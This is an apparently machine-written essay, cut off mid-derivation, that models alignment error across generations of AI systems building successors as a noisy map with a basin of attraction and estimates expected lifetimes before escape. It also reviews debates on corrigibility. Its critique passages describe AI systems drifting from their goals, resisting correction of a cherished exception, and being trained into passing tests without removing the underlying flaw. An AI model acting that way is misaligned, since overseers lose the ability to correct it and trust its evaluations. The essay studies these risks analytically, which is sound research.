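# Random Escape from an Alignment Basin and the Expected Number of AI Generations Before Failure

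## AI lineages, alignment error and the claim that alignment has a basin

An AI lineage is a chain of AI systems in which each one does much of the work of building the next. Each step from a system to its successor is a generation. Alignment is the degree to which a system's goals and conduct match what its developers intended. A developer may align the first system in a lineage with great care but have little direct involvement in the tenth, because by then AI systems are choosing the training data, writing the training code and grading the results. Through this work, a flaw in the ninth system can reach the tenth, and the process may also introduce new ones.

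The alignment error x is a number for how far a system's goals and conduct are from the intended ones, with x = 0 for full alignment. If a system can go wrong in several independent ways, x is a list of numbers. Nobody knows how to measure x in a real model, but defining it makes it easier to state clearly how error might change down a lineage. People disagree about how it would change. Some expect errors to add up, so that any lineage goes bad if it runs long enough. Others expect each system to help repair the flaws it inherits, so that small errors shrink and only a large one, or an unlucky run of small ones, does lasting harm. This second group says alignment has a basin of attraction, a term from the study of dynamical systems for a region from which a process runs back toward the same place, as water anywhere in a bowl runs to the bottom.

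### How much of AI development AI systems did in 2026

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The essay states that nobody had achieved this yet, but AI was doing a large and growing share of the work at Anthropic. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

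People still mostly chose what to work on. Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and had another Claude model judge whose next step was better. Mythos Preview beat the human 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments where the human had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. The 64% figure therefore compares the model with researchers when they had made mistakes, as judged by a Claude model, and does not show parity in research judgement.

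Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote that essay, had surveyed the public evidence shortly before in *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter. Clark (2026) put the chance that a frontier model autonomously trains its own successor at about 60% by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027. His evidence includes PostTrainBench, a benchmark on which AI agents take small models with public weights and train them further. This is a small-scale version of a generation, since one AI system trains another. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, about half the 51% scored by the versions that human researchers at leading laboratories had made.

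AI systems had also begun to do some of the correcting. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced the failures significantly and also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against. In Anthropic's account of this work, Claude Sonnet 5 proposed fixes for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is evidence that AI systems can make a model more aligned, at least on failures that people already know how to measure. It also shows that a real lineage may be more complicated than a chain, since the model making the repairs was not simply the parent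 of the model being repaired.

AI lineages may not start at all. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that self-improvement is substantially less likely than people assume. The usual view is that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because better capabilities serve almost any goal. Salib's objection applies mostly to lineages that AI systems start on their own initiative. A company can still produce a lineage by directing its models to build the next ones, even if the models don't want to improve themselves.

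It is also unclear what should count as one generation. It could be a public release, a full training run from scratch, or a single fine-tuning update (a round of further training on an existing model). The choice greatly affects how long fifty generations take. The Claude models whose speedups Clark lists came out in May 2025, November 2025, February 2026 and April 2026, roughly one every four months. At that pace, fifty releases would take nearly seventeen years, while fifty fine-tuning updates at one a day would take seven weeks. Fifty full training runs would take somewhere in between, because developers train models that they never release.

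These cases also differ in how error is inherited. A fine-tuning update starts from the predecessor's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so it begins with the predecessor's error. A run from scratch starts with fresh weights and can inherit the old error only through the data, code and grading that the predecessor supplied. A "per generation" figure therefore means little unless we know which case it refers to, and most of the figures below come without that information.

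### The compounding argument

Clark puts the pessimistic case in a couple of sentences. Suppose an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate. Put it in a loop, and it is 95.12% accurate after 50 generations and 60.5% accurate after 500. The sum is just 0.999 multiplied by itself once for each generation (0.999 to the power 500 is nearer 60.6%, but nothing hangs on that). Other starting values show how the result moves:

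| Accuracy per generation | After 50 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

Cutting the failure rate tenfold lets the lineage run ten times as long before it reaches the same figure, but it doesn't stop the decline. Clark makes an exception for an approach that is "100% accurate" and has a theoretical basis for staying that accurate as systems get smarter.

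The 60% can be read in two ways. It could be a probability, where each generation has a one-in-a-thousand risk of irreversible failure and 60% of lineages have escaped it after 500 generations. A constant risk of that kind also gives a mean lifetime of a thousand generations. Or it could be a degree of fidelity, as with repeated photocopying, where every lineage is 60% aligned after 500 generations. Clark's wording fits the second reading slightly better. The two are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is the same, but they call for different remedies, since lost fidelity can be restored between generations while an irreversible failure has to be prevented.

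Both readings assume that the loss per generation stays the same and that nothing repairs it. Clark gives reasons to doubt that the loss is constant. He notes that models often detect when someone is testing them, that a badly built training task can teach a model to cheat, and that AI systems may fundamentally change how developers train AI. All of these could make later generations less reliable than early ones, so a 99.9% figure that is accurate at the start would be too high by the end. Anthropic's essay raises the same concern without calculating the effect, saying that the rare misalignment of present models might compound as they build successors, "growing more frequent but less understood".

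The idea predates Clark's newsletter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of other agents very like themselves, goals included, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Their abstract concerns the logic of that approval and does not calculate a cumulative failure rate. But the argument for wanting something like proof in this setting was very close to Clark's point. If every self-modification carries an independent chance of catastrophe, the total chance rises with the number of modifications, so a safe design must keep that independent risk negligible.

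Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. An agent that requires proof before trusting a successor therefore has trouble trusting one that reasons as powerfully as it does. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski (2025) describes this obstacle, credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. These results concern idealised decision-makers and do not establish how often a real training run miscopies a goal.

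A statistical argument can also bound the total risk of an endless chain of risky steps, without a proof for each step. Suppose some nonnegative measure of risk never rises on average from one generation to the next, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale, and its chance of ever reaching a hundred times its starting value is at most 1 in 100. Steps toward failure must be offset, on average, by steps away from it. Clark's decline follows from independent risks that are never offset, so the question is whether anything in AI development offsets them.

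### Why errors might shrink

The best-known answer is Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility*, whose central passage Wei Dai quotes in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. A corrigible system, roughly, is one that accepts correction and helps its overseers to correct it. Christiano grants the compounding argument for ordinary agents. An agent generally prefers to build agents that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion will persist or drift further. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the *overseer's* preferences. It may have only a rough idea of those preferences, but it knows that the overseer would rather have that idea improved than made worse. He concludes that a whole neighbourhood of starting points leads to the same place, so developers need only get "close enough".

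Christiano applied this to AI systems designing AI systems. He compared the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, not on a balance beam where one may fall at any moment. The walkers stay on the right path "as long as they don't jump to a completely different part of the landscape". *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes this comparison before attacking it. Max Harms, whose CAST proposal makes corrigibility an AI's single goal, relies on a similar mechanism, in which an AI that is almost corrigible will help its developers make it more corrigible.

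Suppose a lineage has Clark's loss of 0.001 per generation, on the photocopy reading, but each generation also removes a fifth of the shortfall it inherits. The shortfall grows to 0.005, where the fifth removed equals the 0.001 added. Alignment therefore levels off at 99.5%, whereas without correction it falls to about 60% after 500 generations. The contraction factor, a, is the share of error left after one generation of correction, here 0.8. Christiano's ordinary agent has a = 1. His claim about corrigible agents amounts to saying that their a is below 1, at least near the target.

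Dai questions the word "target", because the overseer is a person or an institution and may be wrong about its own values. He mentions people who give too much weight to the ideology of their day, people with no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, and people who don't know which novel experiences or self-modifications are safe. The overseer and the corrigible AI then form an agent with a distorted version of the overseer's true preferences, which is the situation Christiano began from. Calling the pair safe requires a second basin, around the true values. If that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also benefit from it, which would weaken Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility. In the model, x therefore depends on which target one sets as zero, since a lineage could converge on what its overseers ask for and stay far from what they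 would want on reflection.

One respondent told Dai that a broad basin probably exists if people are "appropriately careful", and that it is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. The thick directions would be those where mistakes are easy to notice. The respondent argued that it is harder to be wrong about broad principles of learning and reasoning than about particular questions of value, and that a system with good enough principles can use them to find its own errors faster than it makes new ones. A series of systems, each built from the last one's best guess, would follow a random walk if they had no common point to converge on. Dai was not reassured. He estimated, generously by his own account, that about three people worked full-time on the philosophy relevant to AI risk, and he thought humanity would need to be lucky enough for the basin to be thick in every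 direction.

Another commenter accepted that alignment has a basin but asked whether it has only one stable state. A society partly built by AI would shape people's opinions, and those people's corrections would shape the AI. Even if people at the time accepted each step, the process might end in any of several stable states, some of which might look terrible to people today. This doesn't refute the basin's pull, but it means a lineage could stabilize with a nonzero alignment error.

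*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* proposes three conditions for the pull toward alignment to work. First, the AI must be willing to change its own goals, and remain willing as long as they differ from human values. This is not trivial, because an agent that uses its present goals to judge a proposed replacement will always prefer the present ones. Second, the changes must be aimed at what humans want, so the AI must already care about that; an AI that does not care starts outside the basin. Third, repeated changes must make net progress toward alignment without taking the AI out of the basin along the way.

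The essay extends this to lineages. An AI built by an AI that humans built still has a purpose that traces back to the humans, through more steps, and every designer along the chain has a motive to keep copying errors small. But they also need the skill to do so. The essay holds that aligning an AI better than its makers did is a large and difficult scientific project, and that the AI and the humans must be able to do it together. So the basin has a boundary in capability as well as in goals, and a well-meaning system falls outside it if it is too weak to contribute to the research. The essay proposes to gauge the basin's size by how much an AI would have to know to follow the argument for correcting itself. That may be a workable guide for choosing training material, but it is not a distance and gives no value for a.

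Noise threatens the condition about the path. Net progress concerns only the average, so a process can improve on average at every step and still leave the basin on a bad draw.

### Doubts about the pull

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* accepts that the basin is an intuitive idea but argues that it fails where it matters. According to the essay, the basin's pull consists in practice of engineers finding problems, understanding them and designing fixes. The essay compares this task to building a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builders can fix the leaks and drag that show up there, but the ship must later survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and more lake tests won't show them how to prepare it for that. They need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The storm corresponds to an AI system that has helped to run ten large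 research projects, has redesigned parts of itself with its engineers' approval, and has thought hard about why it does what it does.

Machine learning makes this worse, according to the essay, because the easiest fix is to collect examples of the bad behaviour and train against them. The behaviour goes away, but nobody can tell whether the training removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test. In terms of alignment error, correction may work well on the visible components of x and leave the hidden ones unchanged. Benchmark scores like those of Chen and colleagues would then show a strong pull even if the hidden components had not moved.

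The author's conclusion that the iterative path is "near guaranteed to fail" is a judgement based on hypothetical designs. The author imagined designs for an intelligent machine and listed the flaws in each that would pass every available test and surface later. The author admits that this exercise may turn up many far-fetched flaws and so overstate the risk, and allows that each problem caught improves the odds at the margin, though the returns fall off quickly. Even if the risk is overstated, tests can only help correct the flaws they detect.

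In the comments under the essay, one reader asked why there should be no middle ground, in which an AI entering the new conditions notices something going wrong and reports it while it is still inclined to. The author accepted that this could happen but thought many changes would be too quick, since an agent that examines a habit and doesn't endorse it usually drops it at once. Readers answered that humans are famously slow to change their behaviour, and that people who lose a religion tend to do so in stages, with suspicions along the way. The speed of change matters for a lineage because gradual change leaves time for correction, while abrupt change looks more like Christiano's jump to another part of the landscape. Another commenter, who had earlier been fairly optimistic about something like a basin, wrote that there was "no real basin keeping it in", only some help in guessing how the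 system or its next generation might go wrong.

The author and a commenter who has defended the basin elsewhere also disagreed about whether the pull wears out. An AI that is unsure what humans value has a reason to accept correction, because a correction is evidence. As evidence accumulates, the uncertainty shrinks, and the author expects such an AI to stop deferring after some number of updates. The commenter argued that a good reasoner that receives corrections it had thought a billion to one against should conclude that it has overlooked a hypothesis and look for it. He added that a more capable system can do more of the correcting itself, so its help grows as humans lose their own ability to spot flaws. Neither has data, but in the model's terms, the author expects a to rise gradually toward 1 over the generations, while the commenter expects it to hold steady or fall.

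The basin's pull could also fail because of the AI's good intentions. In an exchange about corrigibility, a critic describes an AI that is devoted to its supervisor and studies her carefully. It learns how much she loves her best friend and, because it tends to adopt her attitudes, comes to care about the friend too. It then imagines the supervisor trying to hurt the friend, is horrified, and resolves to help her with everything except that. The exception will probably never come up, but the AI is no longer corrigible, even though each small step seemed to follow from its devotion. The critic calls this an argument from a made-up anthropomorphic story, and says the original case for the basin seems to be one too.

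The reply was that this is ordinary goal drift, which could affect an AI with any goal, and that keeping one's goals stable is a skill that improves with intelligence. If an agent has that skill, a definition of corrigibility that is 95% right should produce a system that helps its makers reach 100%. The critic answered that the skill might arrive only after the system had become dangerous, and also gave a counterexample. Suppose an AI always does what its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. Its behavior is more than 99.9% corrigible because the subject rarely comes up, but it will resist any attempt to remove the exception.

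The frog-loving AI has a tiny error if error is measured by how often it misbehaves, but it is outside the basin. Its 99.9% therefore has quite different implications for the next generation than Clark's 99.9%. To be useful for predicting escape, x has to track whether a system still cooperates with its own correction, and the share of correct answers on a test can be a poor guide to that.

The case for a pull toward alignment rests on a plausible mechanism and some benchmark results, while the objections describe plausible ways the mechanism could fail. Both can be right if the basin is wide in the directions that people can see and test, but narrow or absent in others. That seems the most reasonable reading of the dispute, though it doesn't establish how wide or narrow the basin is in any direction.

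### Attractor, basin and edge

A map in one line makes the vocabulary exact. Leave out all randomness for the moment, and let f be the rule that gives a successor's alignment error from its predecessor's. The simplest rule with a pull in it is

f(x) = 0.8x, for x between −1 and 1.

A system with error 0.9 produces a successor with error 0.72, and the next two generations have errors of 0.576 and 0.461. The error halves about every three generations and is below 0.1 after ten. The sequence converges to the attractor, x = 0, and would stay there once it arrived. The basin is the set of starting points from which the sequence converges, here everything between −1 and 1. The basin radius, R, is the distance from the centre to the edge, here 1. Past the edge, the pull no longer operates because the system does not care about correction, works against it, or lacks the competence to help. The count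 of a lineage's generations stops when it first crosses the edge, so what happens afterwards does not affect its lifetime.

The values a = 0.8 and R = 1 are illustrative. Setting R to 1 only fixes the unit of x. The contraction factor a is a real assumption, and nobody has measured it for an AI lineage.

It is also rather convenient to assume that the pull stays equally strong, in proportion to the error, all the way to a sharp edge. In many systems it weakens near the edge. The rule f(x) = 0.8x + 0.2x³ has the same attractor as the straight-line rule, the same edges at −1 and 1, and nearly the same behaviour close to the centre. But from a starting error of 0.9, it reduces the error only to 0.71 after four generations, while the straight-line rule reduces it to 0.37. From a starting error of 1.1, the error grows to 1.15, then 1.22, then 1.34, and keeps growing. A lineage near such an edge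 recovers slowly, which gives chance more generations in which to push it out of the basin.

When x is a list of numbers, the basin is a region in several dimensions, and its edge may be much closer in some directions than in others. Suppose it extends to 1 in one direction but only to 0.2 in another. An error of 0.3 is then harmless in the first direction and fatal in the second, so you can't tell from its size alone whether it is fatal. The terms "thick" and "thin" dimensions refer only to this difference between directions, which is a geometric version of the frog problem.

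Without randomness, a lineage that starts inside the basin stays there forever, and Christiano's "close enough" is enough. But training is partly random, for example in which data are sampled and what a grader misses, so each successor will land somewhat off the point that f gives. Suppose a generation adds a random error of 0.3. At the centre of the basin this does no harm, and correction removes most of it within a few generations. But a lineage already at 0.9 has an expected next error of 0.72, and the same 0.3 in the wrong direction puts it at 1.02, outside the basin. The pull towards the centre makes such coincidences rare, but a long enough lineage gives them many chances to happen. If alignment has a basin, how many generations should one expect a lineage to stay in it?

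## A noisy succession map and the lifetime it implies

Chance enters the succession map as one extra term. If a system has alignment error x, let the error of its successor be

next x = f(x) + σz,

where z is a fresh random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The noise scale σ sets the typical size of the error that one generation adds. The lineage starts at x = 0 and fails in the first generation whose error exceeds R in either direction. The number of generations until then is its lifetime. The expected lifetime, T, is the average over many imagined lineages that start alike and draw different noise.

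Högnäs and Jung (2019), in *Exit times for some nonlinear autoregressive processes*, studied how long a process of this form takes to leave the interval from −1 to 1. They were originally interested in extinction. A population can stay near the number its habitat supports for a very long time, and it must move away from that level before it dies out. Their mathematics does not depend on what x measures, so it applies to AI lineages to the extent that the equation describes them. This is a demanding condition, because the equation assumes that each draw is independent of the earlier ones, that errors have no preferred direction, that σ never changes, and that a successor depends on its predecessor only through x.

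### How far errors spread

Take the linear map f(x) = ax. A generation multiplies the inherited error by a, which multiplies its variance by a², and then adds new noise with variance σ². Starting from zero, the variance is σ² after one generation, σ²(1 + a²) after two and σ²(1 + a² + a⁴) after three. It stops growing at the value v for which a²v + σ² = v, which gives v = σ²/(1 − a²). The square root of v is the stationary spread:

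s = σ/√(1 − a²).

With a = 0.8, the square root is 0.6, so s = σ/0.6. At σ = 0.2, the spread of the errors settles at one third, only 1.67 times what a single generation adds. After ten generations, the spread is within 1% of this value.

Escape depends on R/s, the number of stationary spreads between the centre and the edge. In *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes*, Jung (2012) proved that when the noise is normal and small, the expected lifetime grows exponentially as the noise shrinks, at a rate set by this ratio alone. The strength of the pull and the size of the noise matter only through s.

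Jung's theorem also covers the case where x is a list of numbers. If the edge lies in one direction, only the spread in that direction matters. The earlier basin extends to 1 in one direction and to 0.2 in another. With a = 0.8 and σ = 0.1 in both, the edge is six spreads away in the first direction and 1.2 in the second. After the settling period, an unchecked lineage would be past the nearer edge 23% of the time, so it would probably fail within a few generations, however wide the basin is in the first direction.

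### Bounded and unbounded shocks

Escape is certain in the long run because normal noise has no largest value. At σ = 0.2, a lineage at the centre of the basin leaves in a single generation only if z is above 5 or below −5, which happens about once in 1.7 million draws. The chance is higher from anywhere else in the basin. Each generation therefore removes at least that share of the surviving lineages, so the fraction still in the basin shrinks towards zero.

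The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the expected lifetime. The chance of being outside ten generations after starting at the centre is about 0.00255, and it is higher from any other starting point. Each block of ten generations therefore removes at least 0.255% of the survivors, so T is at most 10/0.00255, or about 3,900 generations. Jung's upper bound on T uses this kind of block argument.

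Suppose instead that no generation can add an error larger than H. In the worst case, every generation adds an error of H in the same direction, so the total error grows from H to H + aH, then to H + aH + a²H, and approaches H/(1 − a) without exceeding it. If H is less than (1 − a)R, this limit lies inside the basin and the lineage never leaves. With a = 0.8 and R = 1, H must be less than 0.2.

Novikov and Kordzakhia (2007), in *Martingales and first passage times of AR(1) sequences*, give this condition for a process with one edge and prove a near-converse. If a shock larger than (1 − a)R has any chance of occurring, the expected time to cross the edge is finite, as long as shocks in the other direction are not extremely large. Under a slightly stronger condition of the same kind, the chance of surviving n generations also falls at least exponentially in n. Adding a second edge can only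 make the exit earlier.

Two kinds of noise with the same σ can therefore have very different consequences. Uniform noise between −H and H has a standard deviation of H/√3. At σ = 0.1, H is about 0.17 and the lineage never escapes, whereas under normal noise with the same σ every lineage eventually escapes. With uniform noise at σ = 0.15, H is about 0.26, and seven near-maximal shocks in a row in one direction are enough for an escape.

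The guarantee also depends on the shape of the map. For the earlier rule f(x) = 0.8x + 0.2x³, the correction x − f(x) is at most 0.077. A steady push just above that would carry the lineage out of the basin, so the bound on H falls from 0.2 to 0.077. Nobody has established a bound of either size for the alignment error that a training run can add. Doing so would require knowing the worst case, which a record of typical training runs doesn't provide.

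### Why the hazard settles

The hazard is the probability that a lineage still inside the basin leaves it in the next generation. It starts low for a lineage that begins at the centre, which takes time to drift to the edge. At σ = 0.2, the chance of being outside is 1 in 1.7 million at the first generation, about 1 in 10,500 at the second, 1 in 2,100 at the third and 1 in 670 at the fifth. By the tenth it is about 1 in 390, close to its final value of 1 in 370. The hazard starts high for a lineage that begins near the edge. From an error of 0.9, the chance of leaving in the next generation is 8%, and it drops as the pull brings the survivors back towards the centre.

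After this settling period the hazard is nearly constant, because the pull toward the centre gradually removes the effect of a lineage's starting error. If two lineages start with different errors and then receive identical shocks, the gap between them shrinks to 0.8 of its size each generation, so 11% of it is left after ten generations and about 1% after twenty. Wherever they started, the surviving lineages end up with the same distribution over the basin, dense at the centre and sparse at the edges, so the same fraction of them escapes each generation.

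Mathematicians call the pattern a quasi-stationary distribution. For normal noise on a bounded basin, its existence follows from Jentzsch's theorem, a classical result about positive operators. Novikov and Kordzakhia prove a weaker result, an exponential limit on how slowly survival can fall, which would allow the hazard to keep changing.

If the settled hazard is h, the expected lifetime T is close to 1/h and the chance of surviving n generations is close to e^(−n/T), so lifetimes are approximately exponential. About half of lineages fail by generation T ln 2 (roughly 0.69T), and about 63% fail before generation T. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of lineages last very long. If T is 1,000 generations, for example, the chance of failure by generation 693 is about 50%.

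An exponential lifetime is also memoryless. If a, σ and R are known and fixed, a lineage that has lasted 500 generations has the same expected remaining lifetime as one that has lasted 50. If those values are unknown, the longer record is still evidence against a high hazard.

### The running example

With a = 0.8 and R = 1, three noise scales give these results:

| Noise scale σ | Spread s | R/s | Chance of being outside | T is at least | Estimated T | Median lifetime |
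|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.0027 | 370 | 560 | 390 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.000063 | 16,000 | 19,000 | 13,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 6 | 0.000000002 | 500 million | 530 million | 370 million |

The fourth column is the chance that a normal variable lies more than R/s standard deviations from its mean. The fifth column is one divided by this chance, which would be the expected lifetime if every generation drew its error independently from the stationary distribution. Successive errors in a lineage are correlated, but this cannot shorten the expected lifetime, because Šidák's inequality implies that jointly normal errors with mean zero are at least as likely to all stay within symmetric limits as independent ones would be.

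The lifetime is longer because excursions cluster. If the pull kept working beyond the edge, a lineage could leave and return. At σ = 0.2, a lineage that is outside in one generation would have about a 27% chance of being outside in the next. Over a long run it would spend 0.27% of its generations outside, but these would be grouped into fewer separate visits than if they were scattered at random, so the first visit would come later. Accounting for this clustering raises T from 370 to about 560. At σ = 0.1, the chance of staying outside is only about 4%, and the correction is nearly zero.

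The values of a, σ and R are illustrative, so none of these lifetimes describes a real lineage. The table is most useful for showing how steeply the lifetimes climb. Halving the noise from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies T by nearly a million. T is similarly sensitive to the contraction factor. With σ held at 0.1, weakening the correction from a = 0.8 to a = 0.9 brings the edge from 6 spreads to 4.4, and the lower bound on T drops from 500 million to about 76,000. Predicting T for a real lineage would require precise values of both a and σ, and an estimate of σ that was wrong by a factor of two would be too inaccurate to use.

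The expected lifetime also depends on the number of ways to fail, though less strongly. If x has 100 independent components, each with an edge at 1 and σ = 0.15, their hazards add, and the expected lifetime falls from 19,000 generations to about 190.

### Two baselines

The simplest alternative omits x. Each generation, starting with the first, fails independently with the same probability p, so there is no settling period and T = 1/p. Clark's argument has this form if his loss per generation is read as a probability.

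The other baseline keeps x and the noise but removes the pull, so a = 1 and errors accumulate as a random walk. Berglund (2021), in *Long-time dynamics of stochastic differential equations*, begins with the textbook case of a walk that moves one step up or down at random, which has variance n after n steps. With steps of scale σ, the variance is nσ² and the typical distance from the start is σ√n, which reaches R when n = R²/σ².

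This rough answer is also a lower bound. The average squared error rises by σ² per generation and must be at least R² at the exit, so T is at least R²/σ². The bound is 25 generations at σ = 0.2, 44 at σ = 0.15 and 100 at σ = 0.1. A walk usually lands a little past the edge when it crosses, which raises the figure for σ = 0.2 to about 31.

The basin's pull extends the expected lifetime about eighteenfold at σ = 0.2, from 31 generations for a random walk to 560, and almost five millionfold at σ = 0.1. Without working correction, halving the noise gives only about four times as many generations, because a random walk's lifetime depends on the square of R/σ. Correction and low noise together therefore extend the lifetime much more than either does alone.

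The walk also helps interpret pessimistic claims about drift. Someone who expects alignment to fail within a few dozen generations may believe that σ is large or that a is 1. Both beliefs imply similar lifetimes, but they need different evidence to support them.

### Published models of drift in AI agents

Some published work on AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools and stored memory) appears to include this calculation already. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) credits an earlier paper with modelling alignment drift as a diffusion process, the continuous-time relative of a random walk. According to the survey, simulations in that paper suggest that behaviour diverges significantly after about 1,000 interactions. Such a figure would be the closest published equivalent of T, though Chu advises treating it as an order-of-magnitude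 estimate.

The survey's reference is to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), which instead proposes a design for controlling what an agent writes into its long-term memory. Lam and colleagues worry that repeated summaries distort facts, turning a note that a user likes mildly spicy food into "loves very spicy food". They measure this drift by comparing numerical representations of the memory and of the truth. Their formal analysis and proposed tests contain no diffusion equation, simulation or figure of 1,000 interactions.

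The analysis does contain a simple bound. If each rewriting of memory adds an error of at most ε, the total after n rewritings is at most nε. If the agent checks its memory against an unalterable log every N rewritings, the total stays below roughly Nε, plus whatever error the check leaves behind. The first bound grows in proportion to n because it allows for every error pointing the same way, whereas a random walk spreads only as the square root of n. Lam and colleagues offer the contrast between linear and bounded drift as a hypothesis for others to test. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it doesn't give a lifetime, and the figure of 1,000 should not be used as one.

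*Agent Drift* (2026) reports simulations of 847 workflows in which a score for an agent's stability fell below the threshold of 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, with half of the cases between 52 and 114. The decline sped up, from 0.08 points per 50 interactions at the start to 0.19 points between interactions 300 and 400. In the succession map, this looks like a value of *a* above 1, where errors compound. But because the workflows were simulated, the acceleration reflects the rules of the simulation and is not evidence that real agents behave this way.

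The closest relative of the noisy map is in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality* (2025), which models the severity of bias in a language model on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average rate of change is

αx(1 − x) − βx² + γ.

The first term makes bias reinforce itself, the second represents alignment training, and γ is a constant baseline. Random noise is added with scale σ₀ + σ₁x. The equation doesn't seem to produce the runaway regime that the paper describes above a critical severity when α is larger than β. With γ = 0, the rate is positive below x = α/(α + β) and negative above it, so severity settles at that point from either side. Alignment training then lowers the level where bias settles but does not create a separate failure region with a boundary to escape across.

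The noise term is still worth borrowing because it makes the random errors larger when severity is already high. In an AI lineage, a partly misaligned system might similarly do less careful work on its successor, or check it less well. The errors would then be larger near the edge, where the lineage is least able to recover from them, and its expected lifetime would be shorter than the table gives for the σ measured near the centre.

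### What sets the hazard

After the settling period, the basin model and Clark's compounding argument predict the same survival curve. A basin with σ = 0.2 loses about 0.18% of its surviving lineages per generation, as does a technique with an independent failure chance of 0.0018 per generation. As long as the noise is unbounded, survival in the basin still falls toward zero, as Clark describes.

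The compounding argument and the basin model differ on where the failure rate comes from. In the compounding argument, p is a basic property of the alignment technique, so a lineage lasts ten times as long only if p falls tenfold. In the basin model, the hazard follows from a, σ and R, and reducing σ by less than a fifth, from 0.2 to about 0.163, makes T ten times longer. If alignment has a basin like the one in the example, modest improvements in training could therefore produce very long lifetimes.

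Clark gives reasons to expect that later generations will be harder to align. If that doubled p, it would halve the expected lifetime, but if it doubled σ from 0.1 to 0.2, it would raise the hazard nearly a millionfold, and a lineage that had seemed safe for any practical purpose would have a median of 390 generations left. The hazard in the basin model is constant only while a, σ and R are constant, and the expected lifetime is far more sensitive to changes in them than to changes in p.

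Developers could distinguish the basin model from independent failure by tracking the error x across generations, if they learned how to measure it. Failure times alone would not be enough, because both accounts fit the same curve. Under the basin model, a system with a high error tends to have a successor with a high error, so plotting each successor's error against its predecessor's would give a line with slope a and scatter σ. Most escapes would also follow a few generations of unusually large error, which would give developers some warning. Under independent failure, the generation before a failure looks like any other, so developers would get no such warning.

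## Escape through many small errors: large deviations and Kramers' law

The lifetime calculations in the running example relied on the linear map keeping the errors normally distributed, which makes the chance of being past the edge a standard number. If the share of error removed changes with distance from the centre, the errors are no longer normal and that method fails. We can instead use large deviation theory, the branch of probability that deals with exponentially small chances, to find the most probable route out of the basin and estimate the lifetime from the probability of that route.

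### The least unlikely route

Touchette (2009), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, introduces the theory with a string of random bits, which behave like fair coin flips. The chance that a fraction r of n flips come up heads is roughly

e^(−nI(r)), where I(r) = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The rate function I is zero at r = ½ and rises on either side. For 70% heads it is 0.0823. With 100 flips the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 3,700, and the exact chance of 70 heads is 1 in 43,000. With 1,000 flips the formula gives 2 × 10⁻³⁶, and the exact chance of 700 heads is 5 × 10⁻³⁸. The formula is too high by a factor of 12 at 100 flips and 36 at 1,000, but these errors are small compared with the fall in the chance itself, which is more than thirty powers of ten. The theory keeps the exponent, which accounts for nearly all of that fall, and omits factors that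 change more slowly with n, such as √n.

The same idea applies to a lineage. Let u be the random error that one generation adds, so u = σz. Under normal noise, the likelihood of u is proportional to e^(−u²/2σ²). The generations draw their errors independently, so the likelihood of a whole sequence of errors is proportional to

e^(−(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)/2σ²).

A sequence with one large error has a larger sum of squares than a sequence of several small errors with the same total, so it is less likely. Suppose there is no pull and a lineage has to move from 0 to 1 in two generations. It could do so with errors of 1 and 0, whose squares sum to 1, or with two errors of 0.5, whose squares sum to 0.5. At σ = 0.2 the second sequence is about 500 times as likely.

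Many sequences of random errors lead out of a basin, but as σ shrinks, those with a larger sum of squared errors become relatively less likely, and the actual escapes concentrate around the sequence with the smallest sum. Grafke, Schäfer and Vanden-Eijnden (2021), in *Sharp asymptotic estimates for expectations, probabilities, and mean first passage times*, note that people have made this observation in fields as far apart as chemistry and quantum theory. The observation reduces a question about chance to a deterministic optimisation problem. For a lineage, the solution is the basin depth, Q, which is the smallest sum of squared random errors that carries the lineage from the centre to the edge.

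### The cheapest way out of a linear basin

Without a pull, Q would be zero, because a lineage could cover the distance R in n equal steps whose squares sum to R²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. A random walk therefore has no exponentially long lifetime. A pull prevents such slow escapes because it shrinks the displacement from early steps before later steps can add to it.

For the linear map, the error after n generations that start at the centre is

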